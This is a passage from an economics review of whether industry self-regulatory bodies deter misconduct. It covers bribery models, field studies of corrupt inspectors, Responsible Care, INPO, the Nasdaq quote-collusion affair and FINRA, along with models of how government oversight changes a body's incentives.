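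The timing of the payment also matters. In Núñez's models, a body can collect a bribe only after it has found misconduct, so bribes give it a reason to look. In Gujarat, an auditor and a factory could agree on a report's contents beforehand, which left the auditor no reason to take measurements. Delhi applicants paid to skip the driving test, and Mexico City technicians measured a different car in place of the customer's. In these cases the bribe replaced the inspection, so it gave inspectors no reason to look for misconduct.

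The exception was the weigh stations, where staff could weigh a truck before settling the bribe. This was the only one of the four cases in which payments clearly rose with the seriousness of the offence. With so few cases, this is only suggestive, but it fits the theory, because an inspector who doesn't know how serious an offence is can't easily charge more for a worse one.

None of the four studies shows that corrupt inspectors reduced misconduct compared with having no inspectors. The Gujarat study provides strong evidence that corrupt inspectors deter less misconduct than more honest ones, at least when a regulator is willing to punish what inspectors report. The Aceh bribes provide some reason to think that corrupt inspectors can deter more misconduct than no inspectors, but Olken and Barron measured the incentive the bribes created, not its effect on drivers.

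A self-regulatory body differs from these inspectors in ways that could make it better or worse. It may have a public reputation to protect, whereas few people living near a Gujarat factory would know who audited it. It also deals with its members for years and can decide how many inspections to fund, so it has much more control over the chance of finding misconduct than an auditor with one client and a fixed schedule of visits.

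The inspectors, on the other hand, had someone above them who could make them more honest. The Gujarat regulator wanted accurate reports, and it let the researchers choose the auditors, check their work and pay them with money raised for the study. A self-regulatory body could do the same with its own inspectors if it wanted accurate reports. If the body profits when misconduct goes unreported, the reform has to come from outside. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period, even the engineers who re-measured pollution in Gujarat could have started colluding with the auditors.

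These studies can't show how much a body would do to protect its reputation, but events in Aceh suggest how an organisation may respond to publicity. In April 2006, the researchers released their early results at a press conference, and the main provincial newspaper ran the story for four days. About two weeks later, the number of checkpoints in the province fell by more than a quarter, though the estimate depends on the statistical method. The newspaper also reported that police had raided and shut down a checkpoint that was collecting bribes. The police acted after outsiders had exposed the bribes, so the episode doesn't show that they would have exposed their own officers.

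## Have industry-run bodies changed their members' conduct?

The inspectors in Gujarat, Aceh, Mexico City and Delhi enforced government rules. Bodies that enforce an industry's own rules are harder to study because outsiders seldom know how the members behave. A body's disciplinary record is little help, since misconduct may be concealed, and the number of recorded offenders may rise only because the body has hired more inspectors.

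In a few industries, however, someone other than the industry body kept records of members' conduct. American chemical plants report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, nuclear plants report their shutdowns to a federal regulator, and stock dealers' price quotes are recorded. Researchers have used these records to compare members with non-members, or to compare members' conduct over time.

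Comparisons with non-members can mislead because firms often choose whether to join. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three problems for self-regulation. Firms with poor records may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members may stop trying after joining (moral hazard), and some firms may benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it (free riding). Adverse selection can make an effective body look useless because its members started with worse records than non-members. A body can also look more effective than it is if the firms that join were going to improve anyway.

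### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that every member had to adopt.

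The association had little power to enforce its codes, as King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Its board consisted of chemical executives, one of whom described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

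The association relied instead on embarrassment and advice. It held thousands of meetings a year, where executives from leading firms could pressure the laggards and engineers could learn what had worked at other firms. Responsible Care is therefore a good test of whether peer pressure is enough without penalties.

King and Lenox studied emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. This was already true in 1990, and they found no sign that dirtier firms rushed to join later or that cleaner ones left.

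After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that the scheme did harm, but more confident that it didn't speed up members' improvement.

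The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over these years, but members improved no faster than they had before 1990, while other firms' progress sped up. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the firms outside it. If so, the scheme did some good that a comparison of members with non-members would miss. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

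In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for the possibility that companies that join differ from those that don't. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they looked for factors that would lead a company to join but wouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, and any change there should be due to membership rather than the pressure in New Jersey.

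By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of that decline. The estimate assumes that what happens at one plant doesn't affect another. If Dow responded to the pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana, the added pollution there would be wrongly attributed to membership.

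A promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership, as King and Lenox describe it, is a kind of insurance. After an accident or a lawsuit, a member can point out that it followed the industry's accepted practice. Shared membership also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which firms are bad, so those firms face less pressure to improve. This would explain both why dirtier firms joined and why they didn't do better afterwards.

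The two studies come close to comparing a member-run body with no body, though government regulation applied to all the plants they covered. The body seems to have had no effect on toxic pollution or made it worse.

#### Accidents

Responsible Care may have done better on safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members had more of these accidents than non-members, but after correcting for the kinds of firm that joined, the researchers estimated that membership prevented about 69% of the accidents members would otherwise have had.

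| Accidents per 100 plants per year | Members, actual | Non-members, actual | Members, predicted without the scheme | Members, predicted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.59 | 1.12 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Accidents linked to process safety or the codes | 1.19 | 0.74 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The size of this effect is hard to believe. The model implies that without the scheme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members actually did. It also predicts more accidents of one kind (6.70) than of all kinds together (4.31), which is impossible. The data include only 304 accidents, and the main results are significant only at the 10% level. A simpler method, which matches members with similar non-members, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants instead of 2.99. The scheme probably prevented some accidents,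 but not necessarily most of them.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible explanation for why a scheme could reduce accidents but not pollution. An accident costs a company money in claims and insurance, and managers can often make one less likely just by paying attention. Workers also have their own reasons to help prevent accidents. Cutting emissions, however, usually requires new equipment, and a company might save nothing by doing it because several of the chemicals were unregulated.

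#### Outside certification

Critics had long complained that members assessed themselves, and from 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no clear effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents either.

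One possible reason is that the certificates cover how a company manages safety and pollution, not how much it emits, so an honest auditor could approve a well-documented system at a heavily polluting plant. These studies measure what certification added to the existing scheme, so they can't show whether the scheme as a whole was working by then.

### Nuclear operators

Much of the industry's case for self-regulation rests on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of 1980, every company running or building a nuclear plant in the United States had joined.

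INPO's structure makes it look easy for its members to influence. They fund it, they lend it many of its inspectors, and its board consists entirely of their executives, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, which covered 2010 testimony by INPO's then chief executive, Jim Ellis. INPO also keeps its findings from the public, so customers can't reward it for exposing a member.

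INPO lets members see how well the others perform. Teams of about 20 people, some from other electricity companies, inspect each site roughly every two years, and INPO then grades the site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president reads the grades aloud to the companies' chief executives in private, and those with poor grades have to explain themselves. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges well-run plants lower premiums.

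INPO is backed by a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. INPO can tell the NRC about a serious problem, and King and Lenox report that it had twice given the agency its own assessment, leading to a shutdown in one case. The best-known dispute concerned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO's inspectors began reporting widespread safety problems there in December 1984. The NRC ordered a shutdown in March 1987, an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO was willing to oppose a member, but more than two years of private criticism had not been enough without the NRC's intervention.

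#### Did INPO make the plants safer?

The industry's performance improved. In his testimony, Ellis said that a typical reactor's annual output rose from about 63% of its maximum possible power in the 1980s to about 91% by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, made a more careful comparison of unplanned shutdowns, most of which begin with an emergency stop that puts heavy stress on a reactor's equipment. A plant can't have an unplanned shutdown while it is idle, so a simple count can mislead. David and colleagues therefore measured how long reactors ran before an unplanned shutdown, using 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants. The average period lasted 26 days in 1976–79, 33 days in 1980–85 and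 53 days in 1986–91.

After allowing for maintenance and refuelling, the study found that most of the fall in risk came after 1985. The fall was largest at the plants that had been worst before the accident, while most of the others showed no significant change. We might expect this from a body that shames its worst performers. However, the NRC was also closing badly run plants for years at a time in the late 1980s, which would produce the same pattern. Plants that had been unlucky before 1979 would also have tended to improve.

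INPO's effect is hard to separate from the NRC's because both changed at once. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat Three Mile Island as the start of a sudden, permanent increase in government regulation. The NRC required more training, redesigned control rooms and closer reporting. From 1988 it also made every operator formally assess how accidents could happen, and safety-related disruptions fell by 8% to 27% a month after operators submitted their assessments. Researchers also have no non-members to compare with members, since every company belonged to INPO.

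The accounts of those involved don't establish whether INPO caused the improvement. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry lobby, treats the improvement as proof of INPO's influence in *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* presents similar figures alongside the agency's own stricter rules. David and colleagues describe the contributions of both INPO and the NRC, but their abstract describes the reforms as led by the NRC.

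The NRC and INPO also both failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in March 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the top of the reactor. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had allowed the company to postpone an inspection, and INPO's visits hadn't prevented the damage.

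INPO afterwards sent the industry a confidential report blaming the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warning that other plants might have the same problem, according to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002). The public learned of this because someone leaked the report to the *New York Times*. Secrecy may make members more willing to be frank with INPO, but it also means that outsiders can judge INPO only by what happens at the plants.

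### The Nasdaq affair

Unlike the chemical association, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) could fine, suspend or expel its member stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the NASD, but the NASD's members had a large say in running it. It also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where many of them worked as dealers. Dealers make money by buying shares at one price and selling them at a slightly higher one, so as a group they gain when the gap between the two prices is wide.

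Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8. If all dealers stick to even eighths, the gap between their buying and selling prices can't be smaller than 25 cents, even where competition would have reduced it to 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at those prices would lose at least $250 to the dealers, instead of $125.

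Christie and Schultz couldn't prove that dealers were colluding, but they found no innocent explanation that fitted the data. Newspapers reported their findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a follow-up study with Jeffrey Harris, they found that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began using odd eighths on the 27th, and the average gap for those shares fell by nearly half.

In 1996, the SEC published a report on the NASD that confirmed the practice. Traders testified that senior colleagues had trained them to follow it and that they considered it the professional way to trade. Dealers sometimes intimidated those who didn't follow it. The SEC concluded that the practice didn't come from natural economic forces. The NASD had known about it since at least 1990 and had not investigated. It had also been lax in enforcing rules that required dealers to honour the prices they quoted and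 to report their trades on time.

The NASD's disciplinary record in those years showed no problem with the dealers' quotes, and the SEC's supervision didn't expose the practice either. Two professors noticed it because they could study the prices, and dealers changed their behaviour within a day of reading about it in the newspapers. Part of the reason may have been the threat of lawsuits, which followed almost at once and eventually cost the dealers about $1 billion.

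Dealers did not need to bribe the NASD in this case. In Núñez's models, a body deals with one guilty member and may gain by exposing that member. Here, a large part of the industry was guilty, and the practice made money for everyone involved in it. An investigation would have cost the members a great deal, even if it had improved the NASD's reputation.

The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The NASD also moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary and gave outsiders more seats on its boards. In January 1997 the SEC (1997) also approved changes to the NASD's rules as part of a wider reform that let investors' orders compete with dealers' quotes. Trading costs fell sharply after the reform. This part of the improvement didn't depend on the NASD policing dealers more closely, since investors could now offer better prices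 than the dealers. In 2005 the SEC again criticised the NASD for its oversight of Nasdaq.

### FINRA's record

In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Members still fund it, but public representatives outnumber industry representatives on its board. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and it can bar them from the business. It runs BrokerCheck, a free public website that shows brokers' disciplinary histories and customer complaints. FINRA thus exposes misconduct routinely, as the accountants' association does through its peer reviews.

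*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, covers every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some large firms more than 15% did. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm, usually one where misconduct was already more common.

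Public exposure seems to have deterred some employers from hiring offenders, but not others. The firms that did hire them could see their records, as could any customers who looked. Egan and his co-authors suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't check. They found more misconduct in places with many elderly people or low levels of education.

The high rate of repeat offending shows that FINRA left many known offenders in the business. FINRA may still deter some brokers, but the records don't show which ones behaved well for fear of punishment, and there is no group of similar American brokers without a self-regulatory body to compare them with. In 2022 FINRA began to apply a rule under which firms that employ unusually many brokers with bad records may have to set aside money for future claims, which makes such brokers more expensive to hire.

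A broker can also ask an arbitrator to erase a customer's complaint from BrokerCheck, for example on the grounds that it was false. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers who had a complaint erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later. If arbitrators had been erasing only baseless complaints, we wouldn't expect those brokers to have such a high rate of later misconduct.

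Customers often had no reason to attend the hearing on a broker's request to erase their complaint, because the firm had usually settled with them by then. The arbitrator therefore heard only the broker's side. Some firms settled only if the customer agreed not to oppose the request, until FINRA banned this condition in 2014. Such a deal has the same effect on the public record as a bribe to the self-regulatory body, except that the customer receives the money. Since October 2023, a panel has had to agree unanimously before erasing a complaint, and state regulators can oppose the request.

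Egan and his co-authors could not count complaints that had been erased from the database, so the true share of advisers with a complaint against them is probably higher than they reported.

### Commodity exchanges

The members of a traditional commodity exchange own it, write its rules and judge one another's conduct. One kind of misconduct they have faced is the corner, in which a trader buys most of the available supply of a commodity such as wheat, along with contracts for its future delivery. People who have promised to deliver wheat then have to buy it from that trader at almost any price.

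Craig Pirrong found in *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges* (1995) that exchanges had the power to punish manipulators but did little to deter them. Defenders of self-regulation argue that exchanges have every reason to stop manipulation, because traders will abandon a market they believe is rigged, but Pirrong found that this argument didn't fit the history.

Pirrong's explanation is that a corner distorts prices for farmers, millers and others who may not belong to the exchange, while the exchange's members keep earning commissions. Intervening is also awkward because any ruling on a disputed contract helps one side at the other's expense, and some of the members making the decision may have money at stake.

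His history is good evidence that corners continued under self-regulation, but weaker evidence of how many there would have been without it, because nobody can observe the same markets without the exchanges' rules.

### Which features accompany success?

Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes can call on outside pressure, for example from campaign groups or a government that might step in. They also assess members clearly and impartially, often with help from third parties, and give members somewhere to negotiate new rules. INPO fits most of this description. King and Lenox had earlier noted that it could rely on the NRC, which the political scientist Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

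But these features haven't been enough elsewhere. The NASD answered to a government agency and still ignored a practice it had known about for years. Responsible Care brought in outside certifiers in 2005, with no measurable benefit on average. King and Lenox point to other unusual features of INPO. It had few members, and government regulation limited competition between them, so they could share what they knew without helping a rival.

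The cases differ more consistently in who the misconduct harms. A serious accident at one nuclear plant could shut down the whole industry, so every member wanted the others to be careful. Safety also saved money in the short run. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites Jeff Place, an INPO executive, as saying that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. On Nasdaq, by contrast, investors paid for the wide price gaps and the dealers shared the proceeds. When traders cornered a market, people outside the exchange bore some of the costs.

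Responsible Care allows a comparison between two kinds of harm, because the same body, with the same members and the same weak sanctions, dealt with both. It seems to have had some success against accidents, which are expensive for the company and embarrassing for the industry, but none against routine pollution, which mostly affects people living nearby. The misconduct that FINRA polices is harder to classify, because a broker who cheats a customer may cost the firm compensation, yet some firms evidently find such brokers worth employing.

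This pattern suggests that members will support a body that stops them from hurting one another more readily than one that stops them from profiting at the expense of outsiders. Customers and governments usually want self-regulation to deter the second kind of misconduct.

With so few cases, however, several explanations fit equally well. INPO had nearly every helpful feature, so we can't tell which of them mattered, or whether the NRC would have achieved the same results alone. Researchers also tend to study bodies that are famous for succeeding or failing, and ordinary trade associations may not resemble them. None of these studies documents a member paying the body to drop a case. The influence they describe came through ownership, board seats and shared interests, so the studies are evidence about capture in the broad sense and only indirectly about bribery.

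Changes under way in the nuclear industry may help distinguish between some of these explanations. In March 2026 the NRC voted for lighter oversight. Together with other recent and proposed changes, this will cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency's chair has defended reduced inspections partly by pointing to the industry's safety culture. The owners of all existing plants still belong to INPO, so if those plants stay as safe as before, that would be some evidence that INPO helps keep them safe.

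Some nuclear companies may also soon operate outside INPO, which would allow a comparison with its members. Camacho reports that nine companies, many of them start-ups, are in a government programme to build new kinds of reactor, and only one has joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Several others say they may join, and insurers could push them to. Their reactors are small and untested, so they would be difficult to compare with the old plants, and serious accidents are so rare that a difference could take many years to appear.

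## How does government regulation change the answer?

INPO's effect on nuclear plants is hard to separate from the NRC's, but in a model we can add a government and see how the self-regulatory body's behaviour changes.

A government can make a self-regulatory body more vigilant by inspecting its work or threatening to take over. But because the body exists, the government may regulate less and customers may take less care. The public could then face more misconduct overall, even if the body deters some.

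### A regulator alongside the body

Núñez Errázuriz added a public regulator to the repeated game, in which customers pay a self-regulatory body less after they hear of misconduct. The regulator might read the body's internal reports, sit in on its meetings and interview its staff, then publish any misconduct the body had found and hidden. Or the regulator might look for misconduct itself, through random checks on members or feedback from customers.

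When a regulator reads the files, the public is more likely to learn of a discovery. In the earlier example, a vigilant body finds misconduct 5% of the time and a lax one 10%. If half of all discoveries leak, vigilance pays only if it costs less than about 16% of the income at stake. If a regulator published every discovery, that limit would rise to about 24%.

As before, this works only if vigilance reduces the number of discoveries. Otherwise the body won't look for misconduct, and its files will contain nothing for the regulator to publish. Where the method works, Núñez Errázuriz expects the body to welcome it, because customers will trust the body more and pay more.

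A regulator that inspects members directly can reduce misconduct even if the body does nothing. In the earlier worked example, the body's chance of detection is √y·x², the penalty is 1 and misconduct can't exceed 0.5. Suppose that half of the body's discoveries leak, and that the regulator has a separate chance of 2x² of finding the misconduct, which it always publishes:

| | Body's vigilance is 0 | Body's vigilance is 25 |
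|---|---|---|
| Misconduct without a regulator | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the public hears of it | 0 | 2.5% |
| Misconduct with a regulator | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Chance that the public hears of it | 12.5% | 2.3% |

Without a regulator, the safest policy for a self-regulatory body that fears scandal is never to look for misconduct, because it then has no findings that could leak. Government regulation makes failing to look much riskier than inspecting. The body then has a reason to be vigilant, but still no reason to announce what it finds.

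The effect of regulation is less certain if the body was already vigilant. In the example, raising vigilance from 0 to 25 cuts misconduct by 0.40 without a regulator but only by about 0.18 with one, so the body may decide inspections are no longer worth the cost. Núñez Errázuriz shows that misconduct could even rise, though he thinks this unlikely. Giving the regulator access to such a body's files is more dependable, because it raises the body's vigilance without making members less responsive to that vigilance.

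These results assume that exposure by the regulator hurts the self-regulatory body as much as a leak does. If customers blamed only the guilty member, the regulator would still deter members but would give the body no new reason to inspect. *A model of self-regulation* also finds that parallel public regulation can strengthen the body's incentive to monitor when customers don't know what kind of body they are dealing with.

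### The threat of taking over

A government may be able to make a self-regulatory body police its members more without inspecting anyone itself. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, studied a body that acts entirely for its members, such as a brokers' association. They found that it investigates fraud less often than customers would like, but that the threat of government enforcement makes it investigate more.

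In their model, a client invests money through an agent. The investment turns out well or badly, and only the agent sees which. Suppose that it yields $200 or $20. After a good result the agent can report a bad one, hand over $20 and keep the other $180. The client can discourage this by promising the agent a fee for reporting a good result, and the fee can be smaller if someone may investigate bad reports. The agent stays honest if:

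u(fee) ≥ (1 − p) · u($180)

Here p is the chance of an investigation, in which a dishonest agent would lose the whole gain, and u is the value the agent puts on a sum of money. More investigations therefore mean lower fees, which is good for clients, but a body that serves the agents would rather keep fees high.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, assign numbers to the model for a laboratory test. The table shows one of their cases without government involvement. The fees and client shares follow from their assumptions.

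| Bad reports that the body investigates | Fee for reporting a good result | Clients who invest | Members' payoff | Clients' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | $83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | $20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

The body chooses to investigate 32%. If it investigated nobody, the fee would be so high that most clients would put their money elsewhere. If it investigated 67%, more clients would invest but the agents would earn little from each. Although the agents compete for business, controlling enforcement lets them keep prices up as a cartel would. An earlier version, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), found that if agents are indifferent to risk, this control is worth as much to them as a monopoly. It also found that the body polices more strictly when clients have better alternatives, and that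 cheaper investigations may lead it to investigate less.

The model can also include a government that acts for the clients. It sees how much the body investigates and then decides whether to do more, though each of its investigations costs four times as much as the body's. If the body investigates nobody, the government investigates 67% of bad reports itself, and the members get a payoff of 8. If the body investigates 32%, the government adds another 32%, and the members get 10. If the body investigates 67%, the government adds nothing, and the members get 11. The body therefore chooses 67%, which DeMarzo and colleagues describe as "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement". As a result, clients get 13 instead of 7.

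No agent cheats in this model, because clients always pay a high enough fee to prevent it. A lax self-regulatory body raises the fee needed but doesn't increase misconduct. Where customers can't offer such a fee, as most patients can't with their doctors, laxity might cause more cheating, but the model doesn't cover that case.

Van Koten and Ortmann ran their test with 168 participants in Prague. Some played the self-regulatory body and others the government, though the instructions used neutral labels. In the first rounds, fewer than half of the pairs typically made the choices that the theory predicts. By the last few of the ten rounds, 50% to 60% did, compared with 11% expected by chance. Those playing the government nearly always responded in their own interest, while those playing the body found it harder to think a move ahead. So people can learn to anticipate a threat when they can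 see the payoffs, but a real body has to guess whether the government would carry out its threat.

The threat also depends on the government knowing how much the body actually investigates. Van Koten (2018) points out in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* that investigation rates are often visible only afterwards. Suppose the body in the table announces a rate of 67% and the government believes it. The body can then secretly investigate only 32% and raise its members' payoff from 11 to 17. A government that expects this will ignore the announcement and investigate 67% of bad reports itself. The body will then investigate none, since the government is already investigating. Members end up with 8 and clients with 6, so both are worse off than if the body could make a believable promise.

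Van Koten's own experiments supported this prediction. He proposes fairly light supervision, in which the government checks that the body does what it announced and penalises it if it doesn't. This resembles Núñez Errázuriz's regulator with access to the files. Both results suggest that a government should examine a self-regulatory body's internal workings even when it lets that body inspect its members.

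### When do firms keep promises to police themselves?

The best field evidence on this comes from individual firms. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Firms were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

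Short and Toffel's finding about surveillance fits the models above. Their finding about threats seems to contradict DeMarzo and colleagues, but the two papers consider different kinds of threat. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the government threatens to inspect an industry that doesn't inspect itself, which is a threat of more surveillance. Short and Toffel studied firms that promised to police themselves while facing possible punishment. Those firms may have promised only to placate the regulator, or they may have been worse firms to begin with.

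Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their evidence concerns firms policing themselves, so it doesn't show directly how an industry body would respond to surveillance. But their result for firms with poor compliance is still relevant to an industry body, because those are the members it most needs to change. Short told Ruvinsky in *Virtue or Else* that activists can add "another set of eyeballs" where regulators are not watching.

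### Making silence more expensive

None of the models in this section so far includes bribery. In the basic model of bribery, which assumes that nobody discovers the cover-up, a caught member bribes the body to stay silent whenever the penalty, T, is larger than the reputation gain, R. The model changes if an outsider can discover the cover-up with probability q. If that happens, the member faces T plus an extra penalty, F, for the bribe, and the body loses L, which might include a fine, its official recognition or the trust of its customers.

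The body now needs at least R + qL to stay silent, and the member will pay at most T − q(T + F). They can make a deal only if:

R + q(L + T + F) < T

This adapts Polinsky and Shavell's condition for public enforcers, with the difference that the member still has to pay the original penalty once the cover-up comes to light. In the earlier example, T was $10,000 and R was $4,000. Let F be $10,000 and L be $30,000, and suppose that the two sides split any gain evenly:

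| Chance of discovery | Possible bribes | Bribe with an even split | Member's expected cost when caught | Body's expected gain from catching a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,000–$10,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| 5% | $5,500–$9,000 | $7,250 | $8,250 | $5,750 |
| 10% | $7,000–$8,000 | $7,500 | $9,500 | $4,500 |
| 12% or more | none | none | $10,000 | $4,000 |

The member's total expected cost rises towards the full penalty, and at 12% the two sides have nothing left to bargain over. As in Polinsky and Shavell's example, outside checks can strengthen deterrence even if they stop no bribes, provided the body keeps looking for misconduct as hard as before.

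The self-regulatory body may not look for misconduct, because its gain from each discovery falls from $7,000 to $4,000, and would fall to zero if exposing misconduct damaged its reputation. To give it a reason to look, the government could penalise the body for serious misconduct it missed as well as misconduct it hid, and waive the penalty when the body reports the misconduct first.

Random re-checks, like those in Gujarat, are the most direct way to increase the chance of discovery. They are harder to do when evidence disappears or when only the self-regulatory body has the expertise to understand it.

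Whistleblowers can reveal what a repeat check would miss, such as a finding that managers removed from a report. But people who could report misconduct can also demand money to stay silent. *Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports* (Angelucci and Russo, 2017) cites a model by Felli and Hortala-Vallve (2014) in which a whistleblowing scheme can deter bribery but may encourage extortion if the government designs it carelessly.

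Angelucci and Russo propose a way for firms to bypass corrupt officials. In their model, entrepreneurs need permits, and officials check whether they have followed the rules. Officials can sell permits to those who haven't or demand money from those who have. If the government pays officials a bonus for refusing permits, they will turn down or extort honest applicants, but if it pays them a flat wage, they will take bribes.

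Under the proposed scheme, before the official decides whether to grant a permit, entrepreneurs can tell the government that they have broken the rules. An entrepreneur who confesses doesn't get a permit but may get a small payment, and the official gets a bonus. If the entrepreneur doesn't confess, the official gets the same pay whether or not the entrepreneur receives a permit.

A rule-breaker whose bribe is turned down will be refused a permit anyway and has nothing to lose by confessing, so the official can expect a confession. The government sets the official's bonus for a denial backed by a confession higher than any bribe the rule-breaker would offer. An honest entrepreneur can refuse to pay a bribe and not confess. The official then gains nothing by denying the permit, and even a small risk of punishment makes it better to grant it. The government doesn't need to verify any of the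 reports.

Some British municipalities use a similar idea for parking fines. They hire private companies as enforcers and pay them bonuses for tickets that drivers don't contest. Drivers who settle early often get a discount.

The scheme would be difficult to use with large companies, because the bonus has to be larger than the bribe and a company might pay millions for a valuable permit. Angelucci and Russo note that the bonuses are worth paying only when corruption does enough harm. The scheme also applies to officials whom the government pays and assigns at random, whereas a self-regulatory body relies on the same members for its budget every year.

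*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency and workplace safety regulator already use a simpler kind of self-reporting, offering amnesty, limited liability and confidentiality to companies that monitor themselves and report violations. This gives a firm an alternative to bribing its industry body. In the example with a 10% chance of discovery, the body would not accept a bribe below $7,000, so a caught member would confess to the government instead if it could pay only $5,000. Being caught would then cost the member $5,000 instead of $9,500, so the leniency would end the bribery but weaken deterrence. A government can limit this problem by offering leniency only to members that confess before the body catches them.

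### When a body takes the place of a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a contest between an industry trying to prevent a law and consumers, who must pay to organise and lobby for it. Firms can avoid the contest by restraining themselves enough that lobbying is no longer worth the cost to consumers.

Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to consumers but winning it would cost them $4 million, leaving a net gain of $6 million. If firms voluntarily offer restraint worth slightly more than $6 million, consumers will not lobby for the law. They are a little better off than if they had won it, the firms avoid stricter rules, and nobody spends money on a political fight. Self-regulation that forestalls a law therefore isn't necessarily bad for the public.

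Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases when membership of conservation groups grew, which the researchers used as a measure of the threat of regulation. The measure is indirect because people who join such groups may also put pressure on firms as customers or neighbours.

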